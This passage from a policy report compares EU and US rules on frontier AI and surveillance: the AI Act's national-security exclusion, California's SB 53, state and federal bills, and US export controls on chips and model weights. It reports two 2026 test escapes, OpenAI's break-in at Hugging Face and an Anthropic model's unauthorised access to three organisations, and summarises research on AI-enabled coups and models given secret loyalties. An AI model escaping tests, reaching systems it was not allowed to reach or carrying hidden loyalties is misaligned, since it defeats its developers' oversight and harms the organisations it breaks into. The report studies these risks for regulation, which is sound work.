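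Open-weight models fit this arrangement badly. The Act exempts the makers of most free, open-source components from the written agreement, but not the developers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how Meta, for example, could agree terms with every contractor that downloads Llama and builds it into a police system. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often much more complex than the roles defined in the Act.

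A separate test applies to companies that retrain the model itself. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company becomes the provider of a new model once its retraining uses a third of the computation used to train the original, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so a contractor could make a model much more willing to help with surveillance without taking on any of the developer's duties.

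### One model and three users

Suppose that a police force, a political party and an intelligence service in the same EU country all use products built on one model, which took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer has the same duties in each case, but the rules for uses differ widely:

| | Police force searching faces | Party targeting voters | Intelligence service linking records |
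|---|---|---|---|
| Bans that may apply | Live searches in public; databases of scraped faces | Harmful manipulation or deception | None |
| High-risk duties | Yes | Yes, if voters see the system's output directly | None |
| Outside approval | For live searches and some searches of recordings | None | Only if national law requires it |
| Supervisor under the Act | Data-protection authority or a similar independent body | The same, unless the AI Office is responsible | None |

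The police force has a photograph of a thief from a shop's security camera. The contractor's tool compares it with a database of faces, and the model explains the possible matches and drafts a report. This search is high-risk but lawful. If the force connected the tool to street cameras and searched passing crowds, the ban on live identification would apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so the force could not avoid the ban by delaying the search by a few minutes.

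To search recordings for a known suspect, the force will need approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. It will not need approval to identify an unknown suspect from facts directly linked to a crime, which probably covers the thief. It may not search recordings when there is no link to a crime, and two people must normally confirm a match before the force acts on it. National lawmakers can exempt police from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate.

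The party uses the model to sort a list of voters by how likely they are to change their minds, and to run a chatbot that argues with them. The chatbot is high-risk because it is meant to influence votes. The sorting tool may not be, since Annex III leaves out campaign tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as those for planning and logistics. The party's lawyers would probably claim this exception, even though choosing whom to approach may affect the result more than the wording of a message. The EU's separate law on political advertising limits the use of personal data for targeting.

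The chatbot must tell voters that they are talking to a machine, but it may still try hard to persuade them. The ban on manipulation applies only if the chatbot uses deceptive or manipulative techniques, impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. It is doubtful whether voting for a different party counts as significant harm to the voter.

The intelligence service links phone records, bank transfers and travel bookings, and asks the model who might disrupt an international summit. If the police did this in an investigation, they would be profiling people, and the high-risk duties would apply. Predicting crimes from the profiles alone would be illegal. Neither rule applies when an intelligence service does the same work solely for national security, and the Act does not require the service to keep logs, test for errors or assess the effects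 on the people it lists.

### The national-security exclusion

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* contains the wording. The Act does not apply to AI systems that someone sells or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private contractor working for an intelligence service is therefore exempt too. The Act also does not affect the member states' own powers over national security.

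Under the Act's preamble, a company that sells one product to both intelligence services and police must comply with the Act. But if an intelligence service takes a product made for the police and uses it for national security, that use is exempt. The national security exclusion covers AI systems and does not release a developer from its duties for a general-purpose model that it also sells to ordinary customers.

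artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the reasons. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and international law already governs war. There is also a practical argument, since an intelligence service cannot describe its methods in a public register. That supports secrecy better than it supports a complete exemption. The Act already lets police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a section that the public cannot see, and lawmakers could have given intelligence services similar duties, with a national oversight body to check them.

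Lawyers dispute whether the Act's national security exclusion is compatible with the case law of the EU's highest court. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when France made telecoms companies keep their customers' data, even though the purpose was national security. But the Act's exclusion expressly covers private companies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* says a future ruling might bring the Act into line with the case law.

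The article also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security. Under the Act, preventing threats to public security is part of law enforcement, so it is not exempt, but a planned bombing threatens both. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, also has police powers, so the same officers may do both kinds of work. The word "exclusively" in the exemption should bring a tool with both uses under the Act. But the agency is the first to classify its own work, and outsiders rarely see enough to object.

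If the police take over an intelligence service's record-linking system, the Act applies to them. But if they receive only the list of names it produces, it is much less clear that they are using an AI system at all.

Other law still limits intelligence services. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required independent authorisation for bulk interception, along with supervision and later review. These safeguards apply whatever software an agency uses, but they do not specify how accurate a model must be before an agency acts on its output.

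### The timetable after the delays

The Act took effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules shortly before most of them were due to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce the model rules; duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes |
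| 2 December 2026 | The bans on sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

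The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up regulators. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be the main point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

The delay does not affect the intelligence service, which had no duties under the Act. The police are already subject to the ban on live face searches, but the rules on searching recordings do not yet apply to them. If the force's tool goes on sale before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the force and its supplier have until August 2030 to comply. Under the same conditions, the party's chatbot could stay exempt indefinitely, since the 2030 deadline covers only systems for public authorities. But avoiding a significant design change may be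 hard, because companies often replace the model behind a chatbot.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

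The Omnibus also gave the AI Office authority over many finished systems, with exceptions such as those that police forces provide themselves. The office supervises products such as ChatGPT, where the same company makes the model and the system, and AI systems built into very large online platforms. It could therefore investigate a developer that used its own chatbot to manipulate voters, which a usage policy cannot prevent. It would still have to show that the chatbot met all the conditions of the ban.

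Enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The last topic suggests that the model rules could let regulators see some of what customers do with the models.

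The most serious cases concern two escapes from tests in the summer of 2026: OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

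Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials and fits an accidental escape poorly. However, the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the Commission's work told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of that assessment. If the exemption applies, the EU's model rules will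 be weakest before release, when a capability trigger is supposed to be most useful.

### Too many duties or too many exceptions

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. A manufacturer could have to satisfy both the Act and an older product-safety law, and a police force may have to assess a contractor's tool twice, once under data-protection law and once for its effects on fundamental rights. Meta said that the Code of Practice created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

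The Omnibus met some of these complaints. It largely moved AI in machinery from the Act to machinery law, and it lets the Commission limit duties that other product laws already impose. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* describes the aim as avoiding duplicate compliance work. Organisations can also reuse parts of a data-protection assessment in a fundamental rights assessment.

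The complaint is weaker when applied to the model rules and the use rules together, because they mostly require different work. A developer that tests whether its model can help make a weapon learns nothing about how often a police tool confuses two faces. The contractor needs information from the developer for its own tests, but it does not have to repeat the developer's tests.

Rights groups make the opposite criticism. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected in 2024 to the exceptions for police, migration authorities and national security, and to letting suppliers decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list was not high-risk. A supplier that does so must still register the system, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to include a summary of its reasons. National regulators can ask for the full assessment, but the public will see only which exception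 the supplier claimed.

Groups concerned with AI safety see a similar weakness in the model rules. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check, for example, how much computation a developer used and what its tests found.

The Act will still offer someone on a police list more than a company's usage policy does. The consolidated *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lets people complain to a regulator, and will also entitle them to an explanation when a decision with serious effects relies on a high-risk system. Someone on the intelligence service's list will have neither right under the Act, and may never learn that the list exists.

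## American frontier AI laws and the argument over what to regulate

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. California and New York regulate the developers of the largest models, Texas and Colorado regulate particular uses, and Congress is considering three bills that focus on models. Almost none of these rules would affect a federal agency that used a model to work out who had attended political meetings.

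### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers would have needed a safety programme before training began. According to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, the bill targeted "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the developers.

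Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's trigger because small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

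These objections call for different remedies. Testing capabilities directly would deal with small but dangerous models. A use trigger would address the concern about settings and sensitive data, but it would do little about a model that explains to a lone user how to make a pathogen, because that user's home would not be classed as a high-risk setting.

### How SB 53 works

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It still relies on a measure of size. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

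A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it protects the weights. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

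No official has to approve the framework, so SB 53 turns the companies' voluntary policies into enforceable promises without setting a minimum standard for them. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, compared with 3 per cent under the EU's rules for AI models. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks.

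Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter AI laws, but the statute supports its point, since it provides for no state inspectors and requires no outside audit.

### Why surveillance falls outside SB 53

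The framework has to cover only "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
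- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose the agency with 50 million phone-location records is a federal law-enforcement agency. Its list of people who attended political meetings meets no part of the definition. Loss of privacy is neither an injury nor damage to property. Any harm comes from thousands of separate decisions about the people on the list, so there is no single incident. The model has not helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and an analyst is supervising it.

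SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which could exempt the list even if it met all these conditions. A city police force or a private contractor could not rely on that exclusion, but its list would still fail the conditions. A covert election campaign would fail them too, because it injures nobody and deceiving voters is not one of the crimes the law lists.

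The strike on the school in Minab killed about three times as many people in one incident as the definition requires. It would probably still fall outside the definition, whatever part a language model played, because people approved the target and the model did not escape their control. If the strike was lawful, the federal exclusion would also apply.

Amendments to the bill added this exclusion, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California had good reason for it, since the US Constitution gives states very little power to regulate federal agencies. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, a classified contract might forbid a developer from telling California about an incident on a military network.

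SB 53's one requirement about use is that developers publish each new model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. This covers an ordinary acceptable-use policy, but probably not special terms for one government customer, such as those Anthropic negotiated with the Pentagon. The law's whistleblower rules protect certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, but an engineer who discovered that a customer was compiling a watchlist would have to rely on some other law.

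Legislators chose this narrow scope to track the most serious dangers from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. California also has other laws on privacy and deepfakes, and Newsom's veto message mentions more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous month.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws cover only harm from a single incident. The New York law differs in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowing fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, but neither difference extends it to surveillance.

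### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, applies regardless of a model's size. It bans making or using AI systems for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. State and local bodies may not use AI for social scoring. They also may not use it to identify a person without consent, whether from biometric data or from images and other media gathered from public sources, if gathering the material would violate that person's legal rights.

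These bans would probably not stop a Texas city's police force that had bought the phone records. Phone locations are not biometric data, and the force bought them from a broker instead of gathering media from public sources. A list of who attended a meeting is not a social score either, although a ranking of residents by how much trouble they cause might be. The Act separately forbids systems made with the "sole intent" of violating constitutional rights, but a police force can nearly always name another aim, such as preventing violence at demonstrations.

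The emphasis on intent protects developers whose customers misuse a general-purpose model. It also requires the Texas attorney general, who alone enforces the Act, to prove what someone was trying to do. Before suing, the attorney general must give the offender 60 days to fix the problem.

Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious state law regulating uses of AI. Its main duty, according to Legal Dive, was to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, health care or essential government services. After complaints from industry, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when an automated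 system has influenced an important decision about them, and on giving them a chance to correct errors and ask for human review.

This approach suits a rejected loan applicant, who knows about the decision and can challenge it, but it is less useful to someone the police have quietly added to a list, who has received no decision to challenge. Colorado's law might help that person later if a state office used the list to refuse them a benefit, but it would not stop the police from making the list.

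### The White House rules for civilian agencies

State laws can do little to control federal agencies, but the White House can give them orders. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memo M-25-21. It sets rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

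For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. The memo presumes that several kinds of police work are high-impact, including identifying suspects.

Of all the rules described so far, this memo comes closest to covering the agency with the phone records. Testing beforehand would be especially useful, because it could show how often the model names the wrong person. But the agency first decides for itself whether the memo applies. It could argue that the list only suggests where officers should look, so it is not the "principal basis" for anything. The memo also does not forbid an agency to track political activity, no matter how accurate the tracking is.

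The memo has wide exemptions. It does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its rules for high-impact AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct important work. People generally cannot sue an agency for violating the memo, and a later administration can withdraw it without asking Congress. The Trump administration's memo replaced one the Biden administration had issued a year earlier.

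### Narayanan and Kapoor: safety depends on context

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for regulating uses. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, a phishing email may contain the same words as a genuine message from a bank. It is dangerous because of its link, which the sender can add after the model has written the text.

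On this view, developers cannot build a model that nobody can misuse, so society should put its main defences where the harm happens. Email services, for example, can block phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. The same reasoning would favour having the laboratories that make synthetic DNA check their orders, which works even if the customer used an open-weight model.

The location case supports the diagnosis, but the remedy is harder to apply there. An email service sees a phishing message before the victim does and has good reason to block it, whereas only the agency sees its own list. A rule about use would need either an inspector with access to the agency's systems or an earlier control, such as a limit on buying the data.

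### The case for testing models first

Supporters of SB 1047 included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many current and former employees of AI companies. In a letter to Newsom, quoted in California Compute's *SB 1047 veto*, they wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether the most powerful models can cause severe harm. California Compute adds that a state worried about smaller models could pass a law on the largest ones and widen it later.

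Like the case for the companies' capability thresholds, the argument depends on some harms being irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor's downstream defences might stop most attackers, but that may not be enough to prevent a pandemic. Regulators could reasonably want checks on both the model and the DNA.

Testing models beforehand helps little in the location case because linking records takes no unusual ability. A state could require developers to train their models to refuse to unmask people, but the rule would need exceptions for trusted customers such as hospitals, and a government agency would probably be among the first to qualify.

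### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company that develops the models. Their law would apply to developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. They argue that many of the dangers come from how a company works, including how it guards its secrets, what it lets models do internally and how it controls its staff. A rule about individual models can miss all of these, and it may become outdated when companies find a new way to train models.

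Spending is easier to verify than capability, and a high spending threshold exempts small companies and academics. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as organisations, without approving every loan or policy. However, a spending threshold could miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a law could add other triggers for such cases.

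This approach has an advantage for regulating surveillance, though the proposal does not emphasise it. A regulator with the right to examine a company could read its government contracts, find out which agencies have special terms, and ask whether anyone checks how they use the model. A test of the model would reveal none of this. But because the regulator would be examining the seller, it would learn nothing about an agency that ran a small company's open-weight model. Anthropic also could not have shown the regulator the Pentagon's prompts, because Anthropic cannot see them.

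The regulator's mandate would also help determine whether it asked about contracts. A company-based law that defined catastrophic risk as SB 53 does would leave out surveillance too.

### Testing for help with a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar propose testing for a political danger directly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because it would no longer need the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers and officials. They describe three ways this could happen:

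- A head of state or company leader replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone with access to a model's training gives it a secret loyalty that survives when other organisations, including the army, start to use it.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and they want outside auditors to check models for hidden loyalties. They would also restrict what senior staff can do with the most capable models and spread access among several parts of government. These measures treat insiders and officials as possible threats, whereas the company frameworks are mostly designed to guard against outsiders and misbehaving models.

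A secret loyalty is a property of a model, so auditors can in principle look for it before release, although they might miss a well-hidden one. The proposal therefore weakens the assumption that political harm can only be regulated through use triggers. Current American law does not require such an audit. Under SB 53, even a deadly coup would count as a catastrophic risk only if the model had also helped with a weapon, acted without oversight or escaped control.

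Compiling the agency's list is far less serious than a coup, and the agency could do it with a model that follows ordinary instructions and has no hidden loyalty. But the point about cooperation also applies to surveillance. The public learned of the US Army's Vietnam-era files on protesters in 1970 because Christopher Pyle, a former army intelligence officer, wrote about them. In a programme that needs 1,500 agents, any of them might object or talk to a journalist. If models do the reading, only a handful of people may know what the programme is for.

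A test for coup assistance would have trouble with lawful steps. Asking a model to plan the arrest of a parliament is an obvious violation, but a threshold strict enough to flag a request to list the people at a meeting would also flag much ordinary police work.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

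| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Form | House bill, since revised | Senate bill | Discussion draft |
| What brings the rules in | Training compute, plus revenue and AI spending (July text) | Releasing an advanced model | Using an advanced model, inside or outside the company |
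| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding safety standards | No | Approval before release | Yes |

The proposals are recent. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on 19 November, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

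The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a rule about models with a rule about companies. It applies to models above 10^26 operations and divides their developers by size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers in each tier have all the duties of the tiers below. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and very large ones also need an assessment by a government-licensed organisation.

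The federal bill goes further than California's SB 53 on accidents. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the loss of control kills or injures someone. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as an incident under the federal bill.

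The July text, however, copies California's exclusion of lawful federal activity, even though Congress, unlike California, has full authority to regulate federal agencies. The sponsors may have wanted to leave spying and policing to specialised laws, but those laws still let agencies buy location data without a warrant. A June draft came slightly closer to covering surveillance. The Future of Privacy Forum found that it did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so it could have counted harm that built up over time. But it recognised only death, serious injury and property damage.

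The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Approval before release would not settle how customers use a model unless the regulator attached conditions about customers. The requirement would also give the government power over its own AI suppliers. In a dispute like the one with Anthropic, an administration could delay a company's next model until the company accepted a lawful-use clause. A court might eventually find this unlawful, but a delay of several months could cost the company enough to make it give in.

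Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would start after 18 months. The evaluators would work inside AI companies, and Hashim and colleagues describe no equivalent for the agencies that use the models.

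Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for similar rules, including mandatory standards and independent audits. The signatories included Common Cause and Public Citizen, which also campaign on democracy and government accountability. They want "the government, not AI companies" to set the standards, which makes sense for runaway models, but in the surveillance cases the government is often the customer.

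The bills could still affect surveillance through the powers they leave to the states. The June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. By July the sponsors had limited the override to catastrophic risks and left state powers over privacy, consumer protection and procurement intact, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that states could still regulate how deployers and users employ AI. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore forbid its own police to run the location search, but it could not stop a federal agency from running it.

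The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which might help a few people on the agency's list. Someone the model wrongly named might argue that the mistake was such an action, if they ever found out. The people it named correctly would have no claim, because the model did what the agency intended.

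## Export controls: item, end use and end user

Export law has combined several kinds of trigger for decades. A government lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence before they leave the country, defined mostly by their technical properties. It also has catch-all controls, which cover unlisted products when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user. The United States and the EU have both cited surveillance as a reason for such controls, so export law is an obvious place to look for a rule against selling a frontier model to another country's secret police.

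### How a product comes to need a licence

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military or security uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on four questions:

| Question | American example | Closest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What is the product? | A chip above a set processing speed | Capability or compute |
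| Where is it going? | A country under a US arms embargo, such as China | User |
| What is it for? | Weapons of mass destruction | Use |
| Who will receive it? | An organisation on the Entity List | User |

The definitions on the list are precise. BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", which is how many trillион operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, which puts it in the most strictly controlled group.

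According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, governments don't rely on lists alone because technology changes faster than the lists do, and a product just below a technical threshold may still be put to the use the government wanted to prevent. Catch-all controls fill these gaps, but they only work if the exporter knows, or should know, what the customer is doing.

### The control on model weights

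In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put AI model weights on the US export control list for the first time. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

The rule also depended on who was exporting. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could send the weights almost anywhere without applying for a licence, though not to countries under an arms embargo.

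BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites mass surveillance as one of the dangers that justified the rule, along with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But the rule would have done little to prevent surveillance. BIS imposed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, because it wanted customers around the world to keep their access. A foreign police force could therefore have used the most powerful American models as long as the weights were not exported.

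BIS also left open-weight models out of the controls, in line with its general practice. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) exempts closed models weaker than the best open ones, whatever their training compute. This was sensible, since a licence cannot keep an ability from someone who can download a better model. The exemption also meant that each open model that surpassed the previous best could have freed some closed models from control.

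The rule made more sense as protection against theft and against rival states acquiring the most advanced weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### Chips, weights and remote access in December 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, withdrew the control on model weights and extended the controls on chips to some customers who use the chips remotely.

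| | January 2025 rule | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licence for every country, with exceptions for allies and small orders | Licence for arms-embargoed and some other countries, now including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |
| Closed model weights | Licence above 10^26 operations, with exceptions | No entry of their own on the list; catch-all controls only |
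| Open model weights | No licence | No licence |
| Remote access | No new limits on using a hosted model | Licence for chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau |

Before this change, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips might rent them in a third country. BIS (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply such customers with more than a set amount of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had them had 90 days to obtain a licence.

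The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. That is low for training a frontier model but very high for surveillance. The surveillance programme priced earlier reads 2 billion tokens a day about 100,000 people. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does roughly 200 billion operations per token, so the programme would need about 4.6 × 10^15 operations a second. A dozen H100s could do this at 40 per cent of their top speed, and a dozen is less than 2 per cent of the threshold.

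BIS was mainly concerned with dangers other than mass surveillance. Its examples of what foreign models might support are weapons, cyberespionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose what people see on social media, because BIS considers them less of a threat. This exemption seems inconsistent with the concern about disinformation, since recommender systems largely determine who sees a post.

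### American rules on end uses and end users

The American catch-all control closest to covering surveillance applies to military intelligence. An exporter needs a licence to send any product under American jurisdiction, listed or not, to the intelligence arm of the armed forces in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Under a related rule, Americans anywhere also need a licence to knowingly provide services that help such a body, even if no product crosses a border. An American company that ran a model on its own servers for a Chinese military intelligence unit could therefore break the rule without exporting the model.

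In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) explained how these rules apply to training AI. A company may need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or a weapons of mass destruction programme. American engineers may also need a licence to help train such a model. The law firm blog CM Trade Law describes this as applying existing prohibitions on support by US persons and on military-intelligence uses.

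The military-intelligence rule does not cover police and civilian agencies, which do most of the surveillance of dissidents. Another American rule counts national police as "military end users" in a few countries, including China and Venezuela. But outside Russia and Belarus, that rule applies only to selected products from the control list, which do not include model weights.

In July 2024, BIS proposed closing this gap with a new category of "foreign-security end users", meaning bodies with the power to arrest, detain, monitor or search people. A police ministry would clearly have qualified, and a data centre that analysed records for one might have too. BIS also proposed adding some facial recognition products to the control list and extending the military-intelligence rule to civilian intelligence agencies.

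BIS does not appear to have issued final versions of these proposals. The proposed police rule would have applied only to listed products, and mainly to arms-embargoed countries. It would not have required a licence for a frontier model, because model weights are no longer listed. The proposal on intelligence agencies was stronger because it also covered unlisted products.

The United States can also put particular organisations on the Entity List, which usually means exporters need a licence to send them any product under American jurisdiction. In October 2019 it listed the police authority of Xinjiang and companies such as Hikvision and SenseTime for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. In 2021 it added NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. BIS warned in its 2025 statement that it might list foreign parties that train models for military intelligence,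 even if they have broken no American rule.

With the Entity List, exporters do not have to work out a customer's intentions, because the government has already judged the customer's conduct. This helps only with customers the government knows about. A ministry can buy through a new, unlisted company, and an exporter that suspects nothing has no reason to apply for a licence.

### The European catch-all for surveillance tools

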